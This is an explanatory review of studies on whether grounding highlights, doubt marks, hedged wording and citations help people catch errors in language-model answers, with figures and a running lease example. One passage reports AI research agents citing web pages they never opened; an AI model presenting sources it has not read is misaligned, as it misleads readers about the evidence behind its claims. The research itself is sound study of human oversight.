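If only overall accuracy matters, checking with highlights is the best of the three options only when p is between about 0.754 and 0.779. Above that range, not checking at all is best. Offices check answers from a model that is 90% correct because missed errors are harmful, which weakens the case for highlights. If a missed error is five times as harmful as a false rejection, highlights are the best option only when p is between about 0.939 and 0.946. All these figures assume that people would detect errors and falsely reject correct answers at the same rates when errors were rare, although half of the answers the students judged were wrong.

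Tagging makes the model more accurate, but on arithmetic the gain is too small to offset the extra errors people miss with highlights. The students missed 45% of errors with highlights and 28% without, so the model would have to make 38% fewer errors to keep the number of missed errors the same. Tagging raised average accuracy on arithmetic from about 87.5% to 90.2%, which removes only about a fifth of the errors. Designers can keep this gain by having the model write the tags and then hiding the colours from the checker, as the experiment did for its comparison group.

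The time saved matters most when there are more answers than people have time to check. At the students' average speeds, a checker gets through 58 plain answers an hour or 76 highlighted ones. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the checker catches about 4.2 errors an hour either way, because the extra speed makes up for the lower detection rate with highlights. An office that sends out the answers it has no time to check would therefore catch about as many errors with highlights as without, but an office that checks every answer would miss more errors with highlights.

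### Real facts in wrong answers

Suppose the clerk gets the answer that the tenant can leave on 2 May, sixty days after 3 March. "Sixty days" and "3 March" would both be coloured and would match the question exactly. The answer is still wrong, because the tenant can't give notice until six months have passed. A grounding highlight shows where a phrase came from, but the checker still has to work out whether the model used the right facts and used them correctly.

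Nguyen and colleagues give several examples of wrong answers that students accepted. In one problem, Arash has ¥90 towards a festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the facts correctly and worked out the club's share as ¥84, but it subtracted only Arash's own money and answered ¥330 instead of ¥246. In another problem, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

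An omission can be even harder to see. One question asked how many field goals a player kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned kicks of 46, 19 and 37 yards, but the model missed the 37-yard kick and answered two. It had not highlighted that kick in the question either, so a student who compared only the highlighted phrases would have found nothing wrong. The same model produces the answer and the highlights, so it is likely to leave a fact it overlooks unhighlighted.

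The students may have been more accepting because matching colours is a quick check that nearly always succeeds, and it is tempting to stop there under a countdown. The experiment didn't record where the students looked, so this is a guess. Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlights can create "a false sense of reliability" and advise people to use them for inspection, not as proof.

A more informative highlight would show how a statement follows from its source. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) propose labels that distinguish quotation, paraphrase, deduction and deduction that depends on an assumption. They argue that a plain "supported" label may discourage readers from asking how the source supports the claim. In the clerk's case, "sixty days" would be a quotation and "2 November" a deduction that assumes local law doesn't override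 the lease. The clerk would do better to spend the two minutes checking the deduction and the assumption. Sarkar and colleagues have not yet tested whether such labels help people catch errors.

### Good and bad highlights in crowdsourcing

Researchers were testing highlights as an aid to quick decisions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to decide whether a scientific abstract described a study of older people, whether it described technology for online social contact, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The highlights marked passages that might help them decide. The workers had no AI answer to accept or reject.

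Two researchers had rated the highlights beforehand. Depending on the group, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights, and the rest had irrelevant or misleading ones. Another group had no highlights. The first experiment collected 14,085 judgments from 1,337 workers, who were paid a fixed rate and had no stated time limit.

Good highlights saved time but did not significantly improve accuracy. For the book reviews, the median decision time fell from 15.62 seconds without highlights to 9.45 seconds when all the highlights were useful, while median accuracy stayed at 94%. Bad highlights could lower accuracy. On the same reviews, the group with 33% useful highlights was significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one with no useful highlights.

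The group shown only useless highlights was also surprisingly fast. On the question about technology, its median time was 18.51 seconds, compared with 32.52 seconds without highlights. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned to ignore the highlights and read elsewhere in the text. This is harder to learn when the highlights are sometimes useful. If a model is right nine times out of ten, a checker has even less reason to ignore the highlights, although they may lead to the wrong conclusion when the model is wrong.

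A second experiment added time pressure by giving workers six long abstracts per page instead of three. Highlights cut the median decision time from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds, and median accuracy was 67% with or without them. But only 23% of the workers assigned to the version without highlights took on the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to the version with highlights. Workers who took it on without highlights may have been more committed, which could have hidden a gain in accuracy from highlights.

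In the third experiment, software chose the highlights. Depending on the program and the question, only 18% to 62% of them were useful, and none of the programs improved accuracy. One program, built to find answers to questions, highlighted a passage even when the abstract contained nothing relevant. Highlighting nothing would have been more helpful in these cases, because the lack of evidence answered the question.

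### Links to cells in a table

Links can do more to expose errors when the likely error is a wrong number. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method for generating text from structured data, such as a report of a basketball game from a table of statistics. For the visiting team's city, the model writes the placeholder `visitor.city`, which names a cell in the table, and a program replaces it with the cell's value, "Portland". When a reader points the cursor at "Portland", the interface shows a description of the cell and highlights it in the table.

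The model cannot miscopy a number that it inserts this way, but it can still link to the wrong cell. In a sample of 20 game reports for each of two models, more than 99% of the links pointed to the right cell. A simple program that searched the table for matching values found the right cell less than half the time, because the same number can appear in many cells.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to each check four game reports, two with links and two without, against the statistics. Each report had a 50% chance of containing a planted error, in which a link pointed to another cell whose value differed by no more than two. Participants had no time limit, but they knew they were being timed and earned a reward for each correct answer. Links reduced the average time from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes. Participants found errors equally often with and without links, though their average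 confidence rose from 4.44 to 4.63 out of 5 with links.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate change in detection, and could easily have missed a fall of ten points. Each of the 60 people checked two reports per version, and half of the reports were wrong, so there were only about 60 chances in total to catch an error with each version.

These links might do less harm than the colours in Highlighted Chain of Thought because the planted errors were numbers taken from the wrong cells, and the link shows which cell a number came from. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37. Pointing at the 38 showed that it was his team's success rate on three-point shots. The link exposed this error, whereas every link in the Arash problem was correct.

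Like other grounding highlights, SymGen is weak when the mistake is in the words between the numbers. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this, and a sample report in their paper, written without links, happens to illustrate it. The report says that the Atlanta Hawks scored 28 points in the first quarter and kept their lead throughout the game. The 28 is correct, but the table shows the Hawks trailing the Orlando Magic 42–45 at half-time. A link from "28" to its cell would have let a reader confirm the number, but would not have shown that the claim about the lead was false.

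### Interfaces that also show the steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had better results with colours when the interface also presented the reasoning one step at a time (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*). One version gave each quantity in a maths problem its own colour, listed the quantities beside the problem and let the reader move through the solution with buttons. Another drew the solution as a diagram, with arrows from each quantity to the results that used it. One member of the team also worked on Highlighted Chain of Thought.

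The analysis covered 125 undergraduates, who each judged ten solutions without a time limit. Those who read plain text were right 73.5% of the time, those who saw the coloured steps 80.6%, and those who saw the diagram 85.6%. Average times ranged from 57.9 seconds for the diagram to 64.7 seconds for plain text, but no difference in time between any two versions was statistically significant.

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every one would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. The higher scores could therefore be partly due to students being more willing to reject solutions. But students also had to name the faulty step, which is harder to guess. They named the right one 66.1% of the time with plain text, 79.3% with coloured steps and 85.2% with the diagram. This is good evidence that the new versions helped them find errors. There is little evidence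 about false rejections, because each student saw only one correct solution.

The paper also gives exactly the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures. The separate comparisons between versions do differ.

Zhou and colleagues changed the layout, colours and pace together, so their study can't show which change helped. The step-by-step display may have helped because it shows readers the reasoning, whereas the earlier highlights drew attention mainly to the facts. Nobody has yet tested this display under a two-minute limit or with a model that is usually right.

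Other recent designs use more than colour to link answers to facts. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an interface that searches the web for evidence for and against each factual step. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a design that breaks a summary into claims and arranges the evidence for them on the screen. In the paper's user study, people checked summaries more accurately and efficiently with this layout than with a simpler one that also had citations and access to the sources.

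More detailed links don't help people who have no time to use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched the claims in a model's answer with claims and evidence in research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model's answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited the text about as much. They liked the idea of checking individual claims, but time pressure, slow loading and a complicated screen kept them from doing much of it.

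## Highlights that mark doubtful words or claims

Uncertainty highlights mark the words or claims that the system rates as likely to be wrong. If the ratings were good, a clerk with two minutes could check only the marked parts. But in a 2026 experiment with 192 people, marking doubtful words made people agree with the model more often, including when it was wrong.

### Where the scores come from

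A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest doubt score uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, scored each word in three steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each token's probability.
2. Average the logarithms over the tokens in the word.
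3. Apply the exponential function to the average and subtract the result from 1.

Their example is the word "uncertainty", which a model might split into "un", "certain" and "ty". If the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.98 and 0.99, their logarithms are −1.61, −0.02 and −0.01, which average −0.55, so the doubt score is 1 − exp(−0.55), or about 0.42. Averaging keeps long words from scoring high just because they have more tokens. It also dilutes the effect of a single doubtful token, since "un" alone would score 0.80.

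A second method is to ask the model how confident it is in a claim or in the whole answer. This takes little compute, but models tend to be overconfident. In *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B answered "True" for 93.8% of its own claims when asked to judge whether they were true.

The third method compares repeated answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues generated one main answer and 20 others with some randomness. Another model split the main answer into claims and decided whether each of the 20 supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The doubt score is

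contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If 12 answers say the clerk's notice period is 60 days, 4 give another period, and 4 don't mention it, the score is 4/16, or 0.25.

Writing 20 extra answers is slow, so Zhang and colleagues built SpanUQ, a small network that learns to predict this score from the model's internal activity as the model writes a single answer. SpanUQ finds and scores the claims and adds less than 3% to the running time, but it needs access to the model's internals.

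Zhang and colleagues also had five people judge 2,000 of the claims, of which 18.6% were wrong. They measured how many errors remained after removing the fifth of the claims with the highest doubt scores. If an interface marked that fifth instead, the results would be:

| Score used | Unmarked claims that are wrong | Share of all errors marked | Marked claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 55% | 51% |
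| Spread of token probabilities | 15.2% | 35% | 32% |
| Model's stated confidence | 16.4% | 29% | 27% |
| Chance | 18.6% | 20% | 19% |

The last two columns follow from the first. Marking claims by token probability or stated confidence works only somewhat better than marking them at random. Stated confidence was at a disadvantage in this test because the model gave one figure for the whole answer, so every claim in it received the same score.

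### True words with low scores and errors with high ones

A low-probability word can still be correct, because the model divides its probability among all the ways a sentence could continue, and many of them may be true. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist. The word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate doubt score because it was not the most predictable continuation. Similarly, the clerk's answer could begin with either "The tenant may leave" or "The earliest date is", so the highlights could mark its first few words even if every fact in it were right.

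*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested three models that write code by filling in gaps instead of working from left to right. The researchers put errors into programs and measured the models' confidence in each token. One model was much less confident on average in the wrong tokens than in the right ones, yet the token it was least confident in was an error in only 9.4% of programs.

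Comparing repeated answers can miss errors, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If a lease requires ninety days and the model misreads the clause as sixty in all 20 answers, the doubt score will be zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't reveal such errors. People judged 5.8% of the claims with the least disagreement to be wrong, while 22.3% of the claims with high disagreement were correct.

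Combining doubt scores with grounding highlights has a similar limit. Nguyen and colleagues had a second model rate the highlights in Highlighted Chain of Thought. It gave low confidence to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in right answers, so most highlights in wrong answers would still look sound.

### Doubt shown for words, steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters how finely an interface divides an answer when it shows doubt. Their 192 participants lived in the United States and had used language models before, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four correct and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web, with no time limit.

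Everyone saw the same answers, but the study assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

- One group saw no doubt scores.
- One saw words shaded in red, darker for greater doubt. They could point at a word to see its score and could hide the marks below a threshold of their choice.
- One saw the reasoning as a diagram, with the main claim linked to arguments for and against it and a percentage for each. These scores came from the model's own statements, which the researchers then adjusted.
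- One saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, also stated by the model.

| | No scores | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Rejected correct answers | 17.3% | 11.4% | 18.0% | 23.4% |
| Final answers correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
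| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The last two rows are calculated from the rates above them. Word marks raised agreement by 5.6 points compared with the group without scores, and no other group's agreement rate differed significantly from that group's. Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so people became more willing to accept an answer but not clearly better at judging it. Neither accuracy nor time per question differed reliably between the groups.

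The size of the harm is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of overreliance figures. Those above come from its text and fit its overall agreement rates. A table in the same paper shows a rise of 11 points instead of 6, from 47.2% without scores to 58.3% with word marks. Sensitivity hardly changes with either set. The statistical evidence for the agreement result is also not very strong. The paper reports it only as p ≤ 0.05, and the study compared three displays on about ten measures, so one such difference could have arisen by chance.

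With a model that is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 81% to 86% at the rates in the table above, although people would catch fewer errors.

The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change how often people agreed with the model, but it cut link clicking from 55.7% to 31.8% and web searching from 34.2% to 24.7%. People who saw the diagram also reported relying on the AI for 74.3% of questions, compared with 67.5% without scores. One said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself.

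The exact clicking rates are doubtful, though the direction of the effect is probably right. The paper also reports that people with the diagram clicked links on 11.8% of questions when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The model was right and wrong equally often, so the overall rate should be about 16%, not 31.8%. One confidence interval for link clicking extends above 100%, which suggests that some of these figures are average numbers of clicks rather than shares of questions.

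Searching less didn't make people less accurate, probably because searching helped so little with these questions. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the answers right. A display that discourages checking could do more harm when checking would settle the question, as when a clerk can find the answer in clause 14.

The experiment also can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display used its own scoring method and graphic. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design as realistic. They also didn't correct the scores for overconfidence, and people might have behaved differently with better-calibrated scores.

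Participants disagreed about the word marks. Some used them as a guide to what needed checking, and others called them "visual noise".

### Better marks for programmers

An earlier experiment with programmers suggests that highlights work better when they mark what a person would probably change. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 employees of a technology company three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex. Each program had errors, and participants had up to ten minutes per program to fix them.

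Each participant worked once without marks, once with marks on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and once with marks on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when fixing the same program. The two kinds of marks covered almost the same number of characters.

| | No marks | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, up to 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
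| Participants who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |

Participants were significantly faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on low-probability tokens. The difference in speed between edit marks and no marks was not quite significant (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed were not significant. The time limit makes the results harder to interpret, because most participants with no marks or with probability marks hadn't finished when time ran out.

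The probability marks were often on correct code, such as the start of a new block or the name of a new variable, where the programmer could have written many things. In one program, the main error was an extra "0". The edit marks were on just that character, while the probability marks were on ordinary words such as "class" and "return". One participant said there were so many marks that they became noise.

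This is close to a best case, because the marks came from people who had already fixed the same programs, while a real product would have to predict edits to new code from records of past work. Even so, participants rated the edit marks only about neutral for usefulness, and some said a mark didn't tell them what was wrong or how to fix it.

### Professional translators and live transcripts

A study of translators gives better evidence that marks can help people catch errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no marks. Others saw marks based on the translation model's own uncertainty, marks from a program trained to find errors, or marks on words that other professionals had agreed to change. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as inverted numbers and negated statements.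 Translators with marks corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without.

The translators mostly didn't notice this benefit. They said the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and they didn't find even the marks based on other professionals' edits useful. The marks didn't make them faster overall either. Two-thirds of the translators who had worked with marks were slower with them on medical texts, while the same share were faster on social media posts. The study describes no time limit for each text and had only three people for each combination of mark type and language, so the gain in detection needs to be tested again with more people and a deadline.

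The effect on editing also differed by language. People translating into Italian edited more than twice as much with highlights as without, while those translating into Dutch edited about a third less. Someone who judged checking by the number of edits would therefore conclude that the highlights increased it in the Italian group and reduced it in the Dutch group.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, found no benefit from underlining doubtful words when people worked under time pressure. They asked 36 German speakers to correct automatic transcripts while listening to the recordings. Participants could not replay the recordings, so the pace of the speech limited their time. They removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% when the interface underlined about 4% of the words,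 and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. These differences were not significant.

The sparser underlines directed attention, since people were more likely to change underlined words than other words. With more underlines, that tendency was no longer significant. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, 10 found them irritating and 7 said they had ignored them after a while.

### Missed errors, needless marks and unmarked text

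Designers have to choose a threshold for turning scores into marks. Marking only the most doubtful words leaves more errors unmarked, but marking more words makes checkers spend more time on correct text, and they may start to ignore the marks.

Kuhn and colleagues measured this trade-off in nine speech recognition systems, using transcripts whose errors they knew. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, only 41% to 55% of the marked words were wrong, and the marks covered 36% to 64% of the errors. For every 100 errors, the system Whisper would mark about 54, along with about 59 correct words. An office would do worse, because it couldn't choose the best threshold without knowing where the errors were. Scores also can't mark words that the system left out.

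A checker in a hurry is likely to read unmarked text as text that the system has checked and found sound. The chance that an unmarked claim is wrong depends on the share of correct claims (p), the share of errors that have marks (r) and the share of all claims that have marks (m):

chance that an unmarked claim is wrong = (1 − p)(1 − r) / (1 − m)

With the SpanUQ figures, the error rate among unmarked claims is 0.186 × 0.45 / 0.80, or about 10.5%, roughly half the 18.6% rate among all claims. Someone who checked only the marked claims, and judged each correctly, would catch 55% of the errors. This is a good result for someone with time to check only a fifth of the claims, since checking a fifth at random would catch 20%, but someone with time to check every claim would miss 45% of the errors by checking only the marked ones.

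It is less clear how much the absence of a mark discourages people from checking. In the code experiment, programmers left 87.1% of the tokens that had no edit mark unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when nothing was marked. This difference may not reflect false reassurance, because the unmarked tokens were also the ones that least needed changing. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that people who saw no marks also left about 87% of these same tokens unchanged.

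In one of the programs, deleting the marked "0" made all the provided tests pass, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with edit marks submitted this faulty version, after an average of 6.84 minutes. So did three of the ten people with probability marks, after an average of 9.05 minutes, and two of the eleven without marks, after 7.53. The edit marks didn't clearly cause the mistake, but they may have led people to stop sooner.

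The mere presence of factuality scores can also reassure people. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants compared a plain answer with six designs that showed how factual its parts were, and rated the model as more trustworthy with all six. The study did not measure whether they caught errors.

### Doubt expressed in words

A model can also put its doubt into the sentence, which saves the reader from having to interpret a colour or a percentage. The choice of words has a large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that began with various phrases:

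| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each is probably based on about 25 judgments. With so few, small differences between phrases mean little, but the gap between phrases that express doubt and phrases that express certainty is far too large to be chance.

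In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases in an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a language model. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate. Impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty, but", was less effective. The first-person hedges had better results than the bar Villavicencio and colleagues used for the whole answer, but the two studies used different answers and scores, so the wording may not explain the difference. Neither study tested time pressure.

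A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model hedges on 40% of its wrong answers and 15% of its correct ones, and a hurried clerk rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest. She catches 40% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects 15% of the correct ones. She can do better only if the hedges prompt her to check the lease. If the model hedged on every answer, she would either reject them all or learn to ignore the hedges.

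### Tools for long answers

A single hedge is too vague for a long answer, but marking every doubtful word gives readers too much to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lists doubtful passages, with those most in need of checking first. The tool marks words, sentences, longer passages and pairs of statements that seem inconsistent. Selecting an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for example with a web search.

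For single passages, a statistical model produces the ranking from signals recorded while the language model writes. Mei and colleagues trained it on 7,059 passages that another model had labelled with the help of web searches. Like the approach that worked better for programmers, this one uses examples of actual errors to interpret the language model's probabilities.

Eighteen people tested U-Lens on biographies and explanations of events or scientific topics. They had to prepare an answer for a teammate and could check only five items, but this didn't limit how long they took. For comparison, each person also worked on another answer with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

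With U-Lens, people took 22.3 minutes, compared with 28.8 with the simpler display. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly, compared with 62.5%, but this difference was not significant. These measures cover only the items people chose to check, so they don't show how many errors people missed in a whole answer.

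The interviews suggest that some participants would have missed errors in unmarked text. One admitted to not reading that text very carefully, and another said they would never have checked an error in an unmarked sentence. A third spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages when not in a hurry. People facing a deadline would probably drop that extra search first.

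## Citations and links to sources

Uncertainty highlights mark claims that may need checking, and citations give the checker something to check them against. Opening a cited source can expose a wrong answer. But citations also make an answer look more reliable, so a checker who doesn't open them can be more likely to accept a wrong one. People rarely open the sources that AI systems cite, so the second effect may matter more.

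Suppose the model has misread the clerk's lease, which requires ninety days' notice, and has put a small numbered link after the words "sixty days". The link exposes the error only if five things happen:

1. The system links to the right source, here the lease.
2. The clerk notices the link.
3. She opens it.
4. She finds clause 14.
5. She compares the clause with the answer and sees that the notice periods differ.

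If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, the link would expose only about a third of such errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The third step probably succeeds far less than 80% of the time.

### Whether the source supports the claim

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) found that GPT-4's citations were significantly worse when it answered first and software then looked for matching passages than when it wrote from passages retrieved beforehand. With passages retrieved beforehand, 95% to 100% of the citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. In 23 of the 34 failures that the researchers classified, the cited text used the same words as the answer but didn't support it. For example, an answer about why people use plain English cited a page on the house style of the International Organization for Standardization. A hurried reader could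 easily miss such a bad link because the page contains the words they expect.

Systems that search the web often cite pages without opening them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured this in AI research agents, which look for information and write a report without a person directing each step. Depending on the set of questions, two OpenAI models opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited, and two of Anthropic's Claude models opened less than 4%. The agents cited the rest from search results, which may have included extracts from the pages, so the models could have seen the relevant passage but probably not much of its context.

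*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined how often cited sources support the summaries that Google's AI writes at the top of its search results. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. Another model, Grok 4.1, split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the sources its summary cited. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. The sources didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Human reviewers checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98.

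The true rate could be lower because the researchers didn't read YouTube, Facebook or other social media pages, which made up 14% of the links. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some sources had also changed before the researchers collected them. On climate topics, which were mostly weather forecasts, only 48% of claims appeared to have support.

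However, the rate of unsupported claims could be higher for someone checking a single link. The researchers counted a claim as supported if any source cited in the summary backed it, and the typical summary cited eight, so a reader who opens only one may find nothing about the claim.

Because a summary usually makes about a dozen claims, many summaries contain at least one unsupported claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that only 41.9% of summaries had support for every claim. In the AI company Oumi's analysis of 1,609 Google summaries, a similar share, 39%, answered the question correctly and had full support. Another 52% answered correctly but made at least one unsupported claim. A checker who rejected every summary with an unsupported claim would therefore reject 57% of those that answered correctly.

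### Noticing and opening the link

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

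The 1% figure is probably somewhat low, because it includes only clicks on the first three links, and only if the source was the next page the person visited. The researchers also collected the summaries in April, by which time some of the links may have changed. But even if people clicked several times as often, clicks would still be rare. The figure comes from everyday searches, though, and many of these people had no particular reason to check the answer.

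People asked to check answers seem to use the links more, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the links. ChatGPT's links got the most attention, but students still moved the mouse over them at a rate of only about 22% and clicked at a rate of about 12%. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. With only 12 students, these rates are rough, and mouse movements don't show whether someone read a source's name without pointing at it.

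*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and respondents reported reviewing the AI's sources as one of their most common methods. In a separate interview, one person said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush.

The studies of clicking set no deadline for individual answers, but a deadline would limit how many sources people could check. A clerk with two minutes to check eight sources would have 15 seconds for each, including the time to load the page and find the passage. In practice she would have to choose one or two, and the links don't show which claims most need checking.

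Seven of the nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined showed a preview when the reader pointed at a link, which is quicker than opening the source. The students pointed at links more often than they clicked them. A preview can reveal that a source is irrelevant, but it may not show enough to confirm the claim.

### Finding the passage: quotation and paraphrase

After opening the lease, the clerk still has to find the right clause. Some academics in the think-aloud study gave up at this point because the model had paraphrased its source. A quotation makes the search easier, since the reader can look for the exact words.

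Worledge and colleagues measured how long people take to check cited answers. They had GPT-4 answer questions in several ways, from stringing quotations together to writing freely. Thirty-one paid workers then decided whether the cited text supported each sentence, with no stated time limit. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote freely, with citations added afterwards, took about three times as long as quoted ones.

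Part of the difference in checking time came from the number of citations. Freely written sentences averaged 3.14 citations each, compared with 1.19 for quoted sentences. Unsupported claims also took longer to check, but less literal sentences were slower to check even when their sources fully supported them.

However, quoted answers are often less useful. They averaged 57 words, while answers that condensed the same material averaged 33 and got higher ratings for usefulness. Quoted answers also tended to give the facts without the conclusion. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four sentences about the films and their directors but did not include the conclusion, which was "no". The clerk would have the same problem, because the lease includes the notice period but not the date the tenant can leave.

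The condensed answer to the film question was a single sentence. Even if that sentence took three times as long to check as a quoted one, the reader would finish sooner than with four quotations, so the time saved per sentence may overstate how much time quoting saves over a whole answer. An answer could also combine condensing and quoting by stating the leaving date and quoting the clauses that support it.

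Finding the quoted words in the source isn't always enough to check a citation. Only 3 of 1,383 citations in the quoted answers were faulty, but all three took the source out of context. One answer quoted a statement about property rights in India from a web page's quiz, which asked readers to decide whether the statement was correct. Someone who found the statement without reading the text around it would have thought the page endorsed it.

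Worledge and colleagues measured how long people took to compare a sentence with its source. They acknowledge that they did not test whether quotations help people detect wrong answers.

### Citations as a sign of reliability

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust answers more when they have citations. Their 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got links to Google results for the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions. The paper describes no time limit.

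Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. The citations appeared only as numbers until participants pointed at them and saw the web address. Before that, participants could not tell a relevant link from a random one, so any extra trust at that point came from the presence of a citation.

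Participants pointed at a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.77%. Ding and colleagues call this checking, although it shows only that someone saw the address, not that they opened the page. Trust was lower for the answers that people checked, but this correlation could mean either that doubtful people checked more or that checking made people doubtful. Answers whose random citations people had checked got an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. This difference was not significant, so there is no sign that random citations still raised trust after people looked at them.

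The evidence that citations raise trust is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The paper compared answers with no, one and five citations, and treated about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave ten. A generally trusting person would rate all ten answers highly, which can make a chance difference between groups look significant. The study also didn't record whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether citations made people accept more wrong ones.

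In a much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. Some answers were wrong. One group saw icons for the sources but couldn't open the sources from the screenshot, so the icons could act only as a sign of reliability. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between this group and people who saw no icons or other indicators.

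The two experiments' results may differ because people care more about their own questions, or because Ding and colleagues' participants saw ten answers instead of one. Participants in the larger experiment also struggled to judge the answers, with or without icons, rating the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.63.

The number and quality of an answer's sources are poor guides to its reliability. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models instructed to cite their sources. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate (97.8%) but was right only 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) and was right 93.7% of the time. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship between citing and accuracy, but these two show that a model can cite sources more often than another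 and still make more errors. In Google's AI summaries, the credibility of the cited websites was almost uncorrelated with whether the sources supported the claims.

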